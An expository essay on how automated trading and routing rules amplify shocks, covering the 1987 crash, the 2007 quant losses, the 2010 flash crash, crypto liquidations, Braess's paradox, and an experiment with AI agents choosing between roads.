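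A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much this can matter. If funds with $60 billion in shares sell 20% after a 10% fall, they sell about $1.2 billion for each 1%. Suppose other investors buy $2 billion for every 1% the price is below what they think the shares are worth. If they know that the sellers are following a formula, their estimate does not change, and a 1% fall leads them to buy the full $2 billion. The loop gain is 1.2/2, or 0.6, so the formulas make an initial fall 2.5 times as large. If the investors instead think that half of any fall reflects bad news, a 1% fall makes shares look only 0.5% too cheap. They buy $1 billion, and the loop gain rises to 1.2. Prices then keep falling until the funds have few shares left to sell or new buyers arrive.

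A fund could therefore reduce the damage by announcing its sales in advance, since buyers would know that bad news had not prompted them. In October 1987, however, some of the traders who could predict the insurers' sales sold ahead of them. Advance notice helps only if it attracts more buyers than such traders, and buyers need time. The Task Force notes that investors who look for undervalued shares do not act by formula and have to gather information before they commit money.

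The model shows that such a crash is possible, but not how many investors misread the selling in 1987. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) still saw no compelling quantitative account of how such seemingly small sales could move prices so far, and set out to supply one.

### The case against blaming the formulas

Share prices collapsed in many countries where portfolio insurance was rare. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. Measured in local currencies, the US decline was the fifth smallest. On 19 October the steep falls started in Asian markets outside Japan, then spread to Europe and then to North America. Countries with computer-directed trading had, on average, smaller falls than those without it. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly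 its market had moved with world share prices in earlier years.

These comparisons are good evidence that prices could have fallen by a fifth without formulas, but weaker evidence on whether formulas made the American fall worse. Asia's collapse on Monday followed three days of heavy selling in the United States, where portfolio insurers had sold $2.1 billion of futures on the Friday alone. The effects of that selling could have spread abroad through fear. With only 23 markets, it is also difficult to separate the effect of computer trading from other differences between countries.

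Shiller doubts the formulas' importance for another reason. Investors had always sold to limit their losses, and those who bought portfolio insurance might have sold anyway. In Shiller's survey just after the crash, 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had a policy of selling when losses reached a limit. Half of the institutions and a third of the individual investors had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. Shiller suggests that this state of mind made people see the previous week's decline as the start of a collapse, and may also have made the insurance popular. But the 5.5% is a share of institutions, not of money, so three very large sellers would barely affect it. The survey also cannot show whether those three would have sold as much, or as fast, without a model.

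Later prices show roughly how much of the fall was temporary. The Dow had closed near 2,507 on 13 October and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 later in the year. Between two thirds and four fifths of the decline lasted, which suggests that investors had come to value shares less. The part that quickly reversed, including the plunge late on Monday after arbitrage had broken down, is more likely to have come from forced selling. The division is not exact, because investors who mistook forced sales for bad news might have kept their lower valuations for months.

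The official investigators differed mostly in emphasis. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, concluded that trading strategies based on futures had made the crash faster and worse but were not its sole cause. A column in the Los Angeles Times (1988) pointed out that none of the American reports recommending new restrictions claimed that the restrictions would have prevented the crash.

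### Similar positions in August 2007

Twenty years later, a number of quantitative hedge funds lost money at the same time, although they did not use a common formula. These funds chose shares with statistical models and traded them by computer. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and profits if their price falls. When the whole market rises or falls, gains on one side should offset losses on the other, so these funds expected little trouble from such moves.

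From 6 to 9 August 2007, several of the most successful of these funds had record losses. A large Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week, and one at Highbridge Capital was down 18% for the month by 8 August. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Events that extreme should almost never happen if a risk model is right, so the models had evidently left something out. The S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August, so the losses were not visible in the overall market.

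Because the funds kept their holdings secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind and looked at when it lost money. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to the difference. If three shares had moved by +3%, 0% and −3%, it would short the first, not trade the second and buy an equal value of the third. The strategy profits when such differences partly reverse and loses when a large investor keeps selling the same shares day after day, so its losses can help detect forced sales.

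Ignoring trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money pursued the same opportunities. Funds could make up for shrinking profits by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 a fund needed positions worth about eight times its capital to match the returns of 1998, when positions of twice its capital had been enough. Applied to all US shares priced between $5 and $2,000, the strategy had these returns in August 2007:

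| Date | Positions of twice the capital | Positions of eight times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With the higher borrowing, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. Funds that still held their positions recovered most of this in Friday's rebound, but many had already reduced theirs as a precaution or because they had reached their lenders' limits.

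Khandani and Lo infer from this pattern that at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed its positions, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had shorted. The other funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

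Borrowing has much the same effect as the multiplier in portfolio insurance. A fund with capital of 100 and positions of 800, half of them short, loses 8 if the shares it owns fall by 1% and those it has shorted rise by 1%. To keep its positions at eight times its remaining capital of 92, it has to cut them by 8%, to 736. A fund with the same capital but positions of 200 would lose 2 and cut its positions by 2%. The increase in borrowing since 1998 would thus have made each fund's reaction to a given price move about four times as strong.

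The funds did not have to communicate to end up with similar positions, because they searched the same historical data for patterns, found the same ones, and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. Many separate funds could therefore act like only a few. Khandani and Lo also ran their strategy on August 1998, when Russia's debt default set off the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and found no disturbance. They thought three things may have changed by 2007: more firms traded both bonds and shares, more money followed these strategies, and the funds borrowed more.

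The sudden rebound supports the idea of forced selling, since bad news about the companies would have lowered their prices for longer. Losses were also especially heavy in several groups of medium-sized companies, where such funds were probably most active. The evidence for a chain reaction is weaker. In the simulation, one very large seller selling over three days would have produced a similar pattern, even if no other fund had reacted. Any account of who sold first and why is a guess, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative.

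Khandani and Lo dated the events more closely in a follow-up, also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, using records of about 805 million trades. They found one burst of forced selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. Their original simulation had missed the beginning because it traded only once a day and showed a small gain on 6 August. The new results also suggest that from 8 August, firms that normally profit by buying from hurried sellers withdrew much of their capital. In 2007, Khandani and Lo had assumed that insiders knew what had happened, but by the follow-up they thought that even the people directly involved might not have seen the wider situation.

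The insurers of 1987 shared a formula, so anyone who knew it could estimate how much they would sell at a given price, and they sold the market as a whole. The funds of 2007 used their own secret programs but held shares in common. No fund could see the others' positions, so none could tell how many would be selling the same shares if it had to sell. The losses were also easy to miss from outside. US exchanges had introduced trading halts after 1987 for steep falls in the whole market, but the market was rising on the first two days of the simulated losses in August 2007.

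## The 2010 flash crash and the evidence on trading algorithms since

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within another 20. No news about companies or the economy explained the fall or the recovery. Unlike the hedge funds' losses of August 2007, the "flash crash" was obvious to anyone watching share prices, and regulators had a record of every trade in the market where it began. Researchers still disagree about its cause.

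Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash for almost five months. Their joint findings, released on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with one large sale.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

Markets were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

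It left the sale to a program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as all traders together had exchanged in the minute before, whatever the price and however fast this completed the order. The joint findings, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, give this sequence:

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
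| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the drop |

The first to buy from the program included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold a position for long. They also included arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. As in 1987, this arbitrage spread the selling from the futures market to the share market, and SPY also fell by about 3%.

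The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell the contracts they had bought, but too few long-term investors were buying, so the firms mostly sold to one another. The joint findings call this a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms accounted for about half of all trading and exchanged roughly 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

### Why volume misled the program

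A large seller has good reason to watch volume. Heavy trading usually means that many people are buying, so the seller can account for a fixed share of it without much effect on the price. On 6 May, however, a growing part of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The program sold more because volume had risen, and its sales gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to trade with one another.

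A rough calculation shows how strong this loop could become. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. A sale of 100 contracts then adds 100 × k to the volume, and the program sells 9 × k more in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09 × k. If the first buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and the gain is only 0.09. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45. Above about 11 times, the gain exceeds 1, and the program's sales would grow every minute until the order was complete. The figures for the last 14 seconds show intense resale, but they don't show how often each of the program's own contracts changed hands.

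The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering, because it set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price.

### The pause, and the shares that kept falling

The exchange's software automatically stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds if waiting orders were about to push the price out of an allowed range, set at six index points in either direction. Meanwhile, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did each morning. The pause gave buyers time to add orders before the next sale, and each side could react to the other's orders.

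Individual shares continued to fall after the E-mini had started to recover. Many high-frequency firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices began to move sharply, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Brokers that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent those orders to the exchanges instead. Falling prices also set off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a share drops to a certain price.

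With so few real buyers left, some of these sales went through at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only as placeholders. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

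The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall in futures, but at almost the same moment, reports of SPY trades began to carry a label marking them as late. Aldrich and colleagues found that these reports had been reaching the market later and later since about the start of the crash. The labels appeared once the delay reached 90 seconds, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who had distrusted the data may have returned when they could tell old prices from new ones, but the delays may equally have been just a by-product of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the pause, the labels or both brought buyers back.

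### Did high-frequency traders change their behavior?

Kirilenko and colleagues had the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They used the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold constantly but kept only small positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. About 190 of the market makers were active on an average day.

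Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers together never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors building up theirs bought. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of those 30,000 contracts.

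The main result is that the high-frequency traders behaved during the crash as they had on the previous days. The statistical relation between their purchases and price changes stayed the same, while the relation for market makers changed. This counts against the idea that high-frequency traders abandoned the E-mini or switched to a special crisis strategy. Their usual behavior could still do harm, however. Shortly before the trading pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further as they sold. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

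On normal days, too, the fast firms tended to buy in the same seconds that prices rose, while market makers tended to sell. Prices then stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a strategy of buying from slower traders who have not yet updated their offers. A firm that holds contracts for a short time can buy from a seller and then sell to a buyer who arrives a little later, but on 6 May those later buyers did not come. The records leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they cannot show how many offers to buy the fast firms canceled.

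### Was the large seller to blame?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the joint findings the next day, pointing out that Waddell & Reed's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. This comparison is weak because the 5.7 million includes every resale. The order was far larger than the few thousand contracts that the intermediaries were willing to hold. By the time of the pause, the program had sold 35,000 contracts, which was about the size of the whole gap between lasting sales and lasting purchases, though the two figures may cover slightly different minutes.

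CME Group also noted that the company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. A program aiming for 9% of the previous minute's volume would produce a share that low when volume is rising quickly. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. Resales by other firms again make the seller's share look small.

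CME Group's best evidence is that more than half of the order was executed while the market was rising. If selling those 40,000 contracts did not prevent a recovery, selling the other 35,000 cannot have been enough on its own to cause a crash. The number of willing buyers had changed between the decline and the recovery. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the figures in the joint findings support it on this point.

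### Broken links between markets

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers a reason why buyers were missing. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller of futures with people who want to buy shares. If they stop, the seller can rely only on buyers of futures. Suppose that buyers of futures take $100 million for each 1% fall in price and buyers of shares take $300 million. A $400 million sale of futures lowers both prices by 1% if the markets are connected, but lowers the futures price by 4% if they are not.

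*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) compares prices of the same security on different exchanges to find out when the connection between markets failed. It reports that these prices moved unusually far apart seconds before the crash, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares in the index that fell most. For instance, the share price of the manufacturer 3M on one exchange diverged from its price on the others just before the shares plunged. Shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash, according to Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge.

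At the widest gap, E-mini contracts were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Arbitrageurs could have profited immediately from such a gap, so most of them must have been unable or unwilling to trade. Waddell & Reed sold most of its contracts in those minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the firm between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order.

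This account is consistent with the joint findings, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling to the share market. While arbitrage worked, it moved part of the selling pressure from the E-mini to shares. Once it failed, all the pressure stayed in the E-mini. The order of events fits this account, but whatever made arbitrageurs stop could also have made other traders stop buying. In that case, the price gaps would be an early symptom rather than a cause. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive".

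### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from his parents' house in London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them, so as to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time. As the market moved, the program repriced the orders to keep them at least three or four price steps above the cheapest offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. On 6 May 2010, the program ran for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of these orders.

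The finance professor Terence Hendershott stated for the regulator that Sarao's program contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day (quoted in FindKnowDo, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*). In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). He cooperated with prosecutors, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

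The plea establishes that Sarao broke the law, but no trial tested whether his orders helped to cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using the full record of E-mini orders, which includes offers far from the current price. They found that distant sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash. On a variety of sample days, however, imbalances between distant buy and sell orders had almost no relation to later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find that the regulators' original account of a large sale in a nervous market fits the data.

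Another reason for doubt is that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days, according to the regulator's own complaint. Spoofing of this kind was evidently not enough to bring down the market. Some firms' algorithms may nevertheless have tracked distant orders and withdrawn because of them. Researchers cannot rule this out because they have no access to the algorithms that were running that day and cannot repeat the event.

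### Algorithms on ordinary days

The flash crash lasted one afternoon, so it is weak evidence of how trading algorithms usually affect a market. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, studied that question using a technical change at the New York Stock Exchange. Comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading would not have answered it, because algorithms may be used more in shares that are easy to trade anyway.

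Until 2003, dealers called specialists, who each handled particular shares, updated the exchange's best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then automated this step over several months, switching some shares before others. Algorithms received faster information about the switched shares and traded them more. The researchers could compare these shares with those not yet switched to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market.

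More algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, especially for large companies' shares. Investors pay this gap when they trade immediately, so trading became cheaper. Dealers also lost less to better-informed traders, probably because algorithms could correct outdated prices before anyone took advantage of them. The study's design provides convincing evidence about normal conditions in 2003, but not about a rare panic or a market where the fastest firms mostly trade with one another.

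The currency market provides a more direct test of whether similar algorithms are dangerous. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2012) studied trading between dealers in euros, dollars and yen from 2003 to 2007. Their data covered most such trading worldwide and recorded whether a person or a computer had started each trade. The computers tended to trade in the same direction at the same time, which suggests that their strategies were similar. Yet this similarity did not make the market more volatile or, on average, reduce its quality. Trades started by people accounted for more of the movement in exchange rates than trades started by computers.

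One of the algorithms' common strategies shows how this is possible. If a euro costs $1.20 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 120 yen. If it costs only 119, a program can buy a euro for 119 yen, sell it for $1.20 and change the dollars into 120 yen. Every program that looks for such price gaps will find the same one and make the same trades, so their actions are highly correlated. But their purchases raise the price of the euro in yen, and once it reaches 120 the trades are no longer profitable. Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithms helped remove these gaps.

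In a 2018 paper, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme price movements in individual US shares. High-frequency traders usually took the other side when one share moved sharply, absorbing part of the pressure, but when several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity from the market than they supplied.

A likely explanation is that diversification reduces risk less when share prices move together. Say a firm holds equal positions in 100 shares whose price changes have a correlation of 0.05. The effective number of independent shares is about 17. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the effective number drops to 1.25, and the typical gain or loss on the whole portfolio becomes nearly four times as large, even if no single share becomes more volatile. A firm with a fixed limit on its losses then has to reduce its positions, and other firms with similar limits have to do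 so at the same time.

### Sudden moves without a large seller

Later episodes began very differently. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Many traders and programs acted on that one report, and share prices dropped and recovered within minutes.

On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and fell back within about 12 minutes, although no important news came out in that time. An official inquiry found no single cause. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* cites that day and the 2010 flash crash as reasons regulators worry about aggressive fast trading. It also cites 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by more than 1,000 points in early trading. The British pound had a flash crash in October 2016.

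A market may sometimes have so few buyers or sellers that almost any trade could start a large move. Aldrich and colleagues raise this possibility for 2010, when any of millions of actions might have set off the crash. The idea fits October 2014 well, and it would explain why investigators keep finding different triggers. But it is hard to refute, because a theory that allows any trigger is compatible with nearly every crash.

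Such breakdowns also occurred before recent technology. The economists Gao and Mizrach found them in US shares in every year from 1993 to 2011. Apart from the financial crisis, they became less common after the Regulation NMS reform, under which fast electronic trading flourished, and 2010 as a whole was not an unusual year. This is good evidence against the view that algorithms have made markets steadily more fragile, but a count of breakdowns gives a brief breakdown in one share the same weight as a fall in the whole market.

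### Forced selling by code in October 2025

People could have stopped the trading programs in 1987 and 2010, but many customers of crypto exchanges can't stop the exchange's software from selling their holdings. A customer with $10 can typically borrow enough to hold $100 of bitcoin. If the price falls by nearly 10%, the loss uses up almost all of the $10, and the software immediately sells the bitcoin, which traders call liquidation.

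Unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, a crypto borrower sells nothing until the limit and then everything. The loop gain therefore depends on how many customers have limits just below the current price. In the following invented example, bad news lowers the price by 5%, and buyers take $200 million of forced sales for each further 1%:

| Total fall so far | Positions that reach their limit | Further fall |
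|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600 million | 3% |
| 8% | $800 million | 4% |
| 12% | $200 million | 1% |
| 13% | none | none |

The second fall is 0.6 times as large as the first, but the third is 1.33 times as large as the second, because many customers have their limits between 5% and 8% below the starting price. The cascade then stops because there are no more positions to sell. Someone who assumed that the gain would stay at 0.6 after the first step would have expected a total fall of 12.5%, which is close to the actual 13% only by luck. With another $2 billion of positions whose limits were between 12% and 13% below the starting price, the price would have dropped by a further 10 percentage points.

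On 10 October 2025, crypto prices fell steeply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and liquidations followed on many exchanges. News reports put them at about $19 billion within a day, a record. That figure is the full value of the positions that exchanges closed, including the borrowed part, not the amount customers lost. If every position had been ten times its owner's stake, customers would have had about $1.9 billion of their own money in them. The $19 billion figure may be too low, since some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations.

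A second dispute concerns the exchanges' own role. On Binance, the largest of them, a digital token designed to stay near one dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it kept much more of its value elsewhere. Customers had used this token as security for their loans. When Binance's software valued it at the local price, their security shrank and their positions came closer to liquidation. This resembles the broken links of 2010, except that here a local price directly caused forced sales. The totals do not show what prices would have done without the forced sales, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the day's fall came from Binance's use of the local price, from liquidations in general, or from the tariff news.

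### When damping gives way

How alike trading programs are matters less than whether their trades remove the reason for trading. The currency programs and the crypto exchanges' software both respond to prices in unison. The currency programs' trades close the price gap that prompted them, so the response ends by itself, but a forced sale on a crypto exchange further lowers the price that prompted it and brings the next customer closer to a forced sale. Waddell & Reed's program similarly responded to trading volume that its own sales helped raise.

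Responses that normally calm a market can absorb only so much selling. The high-frequency traders of 2010 could carry a few thousand contracts from one investor to another, which was enough for most of the week of the crash. Even if they kept trading the same way, that capacity would become inadequate once sellers wanted to get rid of far more contracts than other investors were ready to buy. Aldrich and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a simulated market, where the chance of another flash crash depends on how many fast traders demand immediate sales or purchases relative to slower investors who judge what the shares are worth. Once those slower investors leave, prices can briefly move without regard to value.

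This would explain why evidence from ordinary days and from crashes supports opposite conclusions. The same firms can make trading cheaper for years and still add to the selling when many prices fall together or the links between markets break. Spreads and volatility in calm periods do not measure how much selling the market could absorb. Standing orders are not a safe guide either, because firms can cancel them at any time. On 6 May 2010, buy orders in the E-mini shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level while trading volume was rising.

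## Routing apps and automated ordering since the 1990s

When programs buy a currency because it is cheap, their purchases raise its price until the trade is no longer profitable. Roads and supply chains have similar feedback. A fast route slows down as drivers join it, and a shop that has restocked stops ordering. This feedback does not always work well. Drivers who each pick the fastest route can all end up with longer trips, and a small change in what customers buy can grow into a large swing in factory orders.

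### A new road that makes every trip longer

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everyone down. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel between the same two places by one of two routes. The first route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and continues on a highway that always takes 45 minutes. The second starts on another 45-minute highway and ends on an identical narrow road. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

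The city then opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid both highways. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a highway, so everyone takes the two narrow roads and every trip lasts 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to change, although closing the link would save each driver 15 minutes. An authority that could assign routes would send only 500 drivers over the link, and the average trip would take about 64.7 minutes.

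Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved a limit on such losses. If the delay on every road increases linearly with traffic, drivers who choose their own routes spend at most 4/3 as much total time as they would under the best possible assignment. In Braess's example the ratio is 80 to 64.7, or about 1.24. The ratio reaches 4/3 in a simpler example with two roads. One always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip takes 60 minutes, while an even split would average 45.

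The limit does not hold for roads that slow down abruptly as they fill, as many do. If the delay on the second road rises with the tenth power of its share of drivers, everyone still takes it and needs 60 minutes, while the best assignment averages about 17 minutes, a ratio of 3.5. Steeper curves raise the ratio without bound. The proof also applies only to traffic that has settled, so it does not cover crowds that swing from one road to another.

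According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), researchers have observed Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes traffic worse, in New York, Boston and Seoul. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) cites a similar 2018 result by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that giving some drivers information about more routes can worsen traffic overall, even if no road is built. For those drivers, learning about a shortcut from an app is much like getting a new road.

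### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Braess's drivers know how long each route takes, but people often have to guess what others will do. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if 60 or fewer come. Any forecast that they all believe and act on will be wrong. If the forecast is 30, all 100 go, and if it is 80, nobody does.

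Arthur gave his simulated customers different rules of thumb, such as expecting last week's attendance again or the average of the last few weeks, and each customer used whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance fluctuated around 60. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that low attendance leads more of the rules to recommend going, which brings attendance back up.

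In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. If 101 players flip coins, the two sides typically differ by about 10. If they all follow one rule, the difference is 101. If 55 follow a rule and 46 do the opposite, the difference is only 9, because the two groups largely cancel out. Players with varied strategies can therefore keep the sides more even than coin flips would. But Challet and two other colleagues later showed that players with too little information crowd together and can do worse than if they flipped coins.

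### When most drivers follow an app

A navigation app gives many drivers the same rule. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome to find out what happens as more drivers follow it. They requested real routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. For each service, they raised the share of drivers who followed it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The other drivers took the fastest route they could find with an imperfect knowledge of the roads. The results for heavy traffic, compared with a city where nobody follows an app, were:

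| City | Fall in number of road segments used at full adoption | Carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption, then the benefit shrinks |
| Milan | 4–7% | Google and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full adoption. Bing and Mapbox: about 12% lower at 60–70%, then the benefit shrinks |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service. Beyond that, four of the six services eventually raise emissions, by 0.5–9.1% |

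At low adoption, the apps helped everywhere and spread traffic over slightly more roads. In light traffic, most of them reduced emissions at any level of adoption. The apps did harm in Rome because they sent more cars to major roads that were already busy, whereas Florence had a main road with spare capacity. Cornacchia and colleagues got a similar result on an artificial grid of streets. When all cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. The benefit leveled off only when a second stream of traffic crossed the first, because concentrating traffic is harmful when the favored routes interfere with each other.

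Competition between apps would probably not help much. The routes that different services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations in which drivers used a mixture of services gave similar results. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel use, followed the same pattern.

These simulations contain no feedback. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to jams that their own users caused. Cornacchia and colleagues think the real effect is probably larger, because apps and drivers continually adapt to each other. It could also be smaller, since live information lets an app send drivers around a jam. The size of the benefit also depends on the researchers' assumption about how badly other drivers choose routes. Full adoption is hypothetical for now because people can ignore an app. Fleets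 of driverless taxis would come close to it, but they can also stall in large numbers.

The study measured emissions but not travel time. For travel time, Cornacchia and colleagues cite Google's simulation of its own service in Salt Lake City, which found travel times 6.5% shorter and emissions 1.7% lower. In a 2016 model of Los Angeles by Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen, average travel time fell as more drivers used apps, but traffic grew on local streets in towns beside the highways because the apps revealed shortcuts that other drivers did not know.

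There is much less field evidence. Many documented cases show apps filling particular streets with traffic, but not what happened to traffic across the whole city. A company that ran an experiment would see only its own users, and accidents and roadworks vary from one morning to the next.

One remedy is for an app to spread its users over routes that are almost equally fast. The simulations of Florence and Milan support this indirectly, since emissions were most evenly distributed when half of the drivers followed the app and the rest took more varied routes. Offering each driver two or three alternatives is unlikely to be enough, because most people will pick the first. The app could assign the alternatives instead, which would also make its total correction smaller and so reduce overshoot. But a driver sent on a 31-minute route when a 30-minute one exists has a small reason to switch to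 a competing app.

### AI agents and a self-defeating warning

The language models behind AI agents can reason about what other drivers will do, which might seem to solve Arthur's problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 agents that all ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Each day the agents chose between two identical roads, where the trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on that road. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and independent coin flips give an average of 60.8. All the agents knew their own last five trips. The researchers varied what else they received:

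| Daily message | Average trip | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all agents changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | The crowd swung between roads, less and less strongly |
| The name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | The roads stayed nearly even |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% of agents used one road |

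With no message, the agents overshot like the three navigation services that each tried to clear the same road. With the warning, each agent predicted that the others would move to the emptier road, so hardly any moved. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, trips took 95 and 25 minutes respectively. Any agent on the crowded road would have cut its trip to 26 minutes if it alone had switched. The pattern lasted for all 100 days of an extended run.

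Groups of 20 people who played the same game averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided, and they averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. If such agents acted for paying customers, those customers would have the longer trips even though the group's average had improved.

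The effect varied between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, the average trip under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

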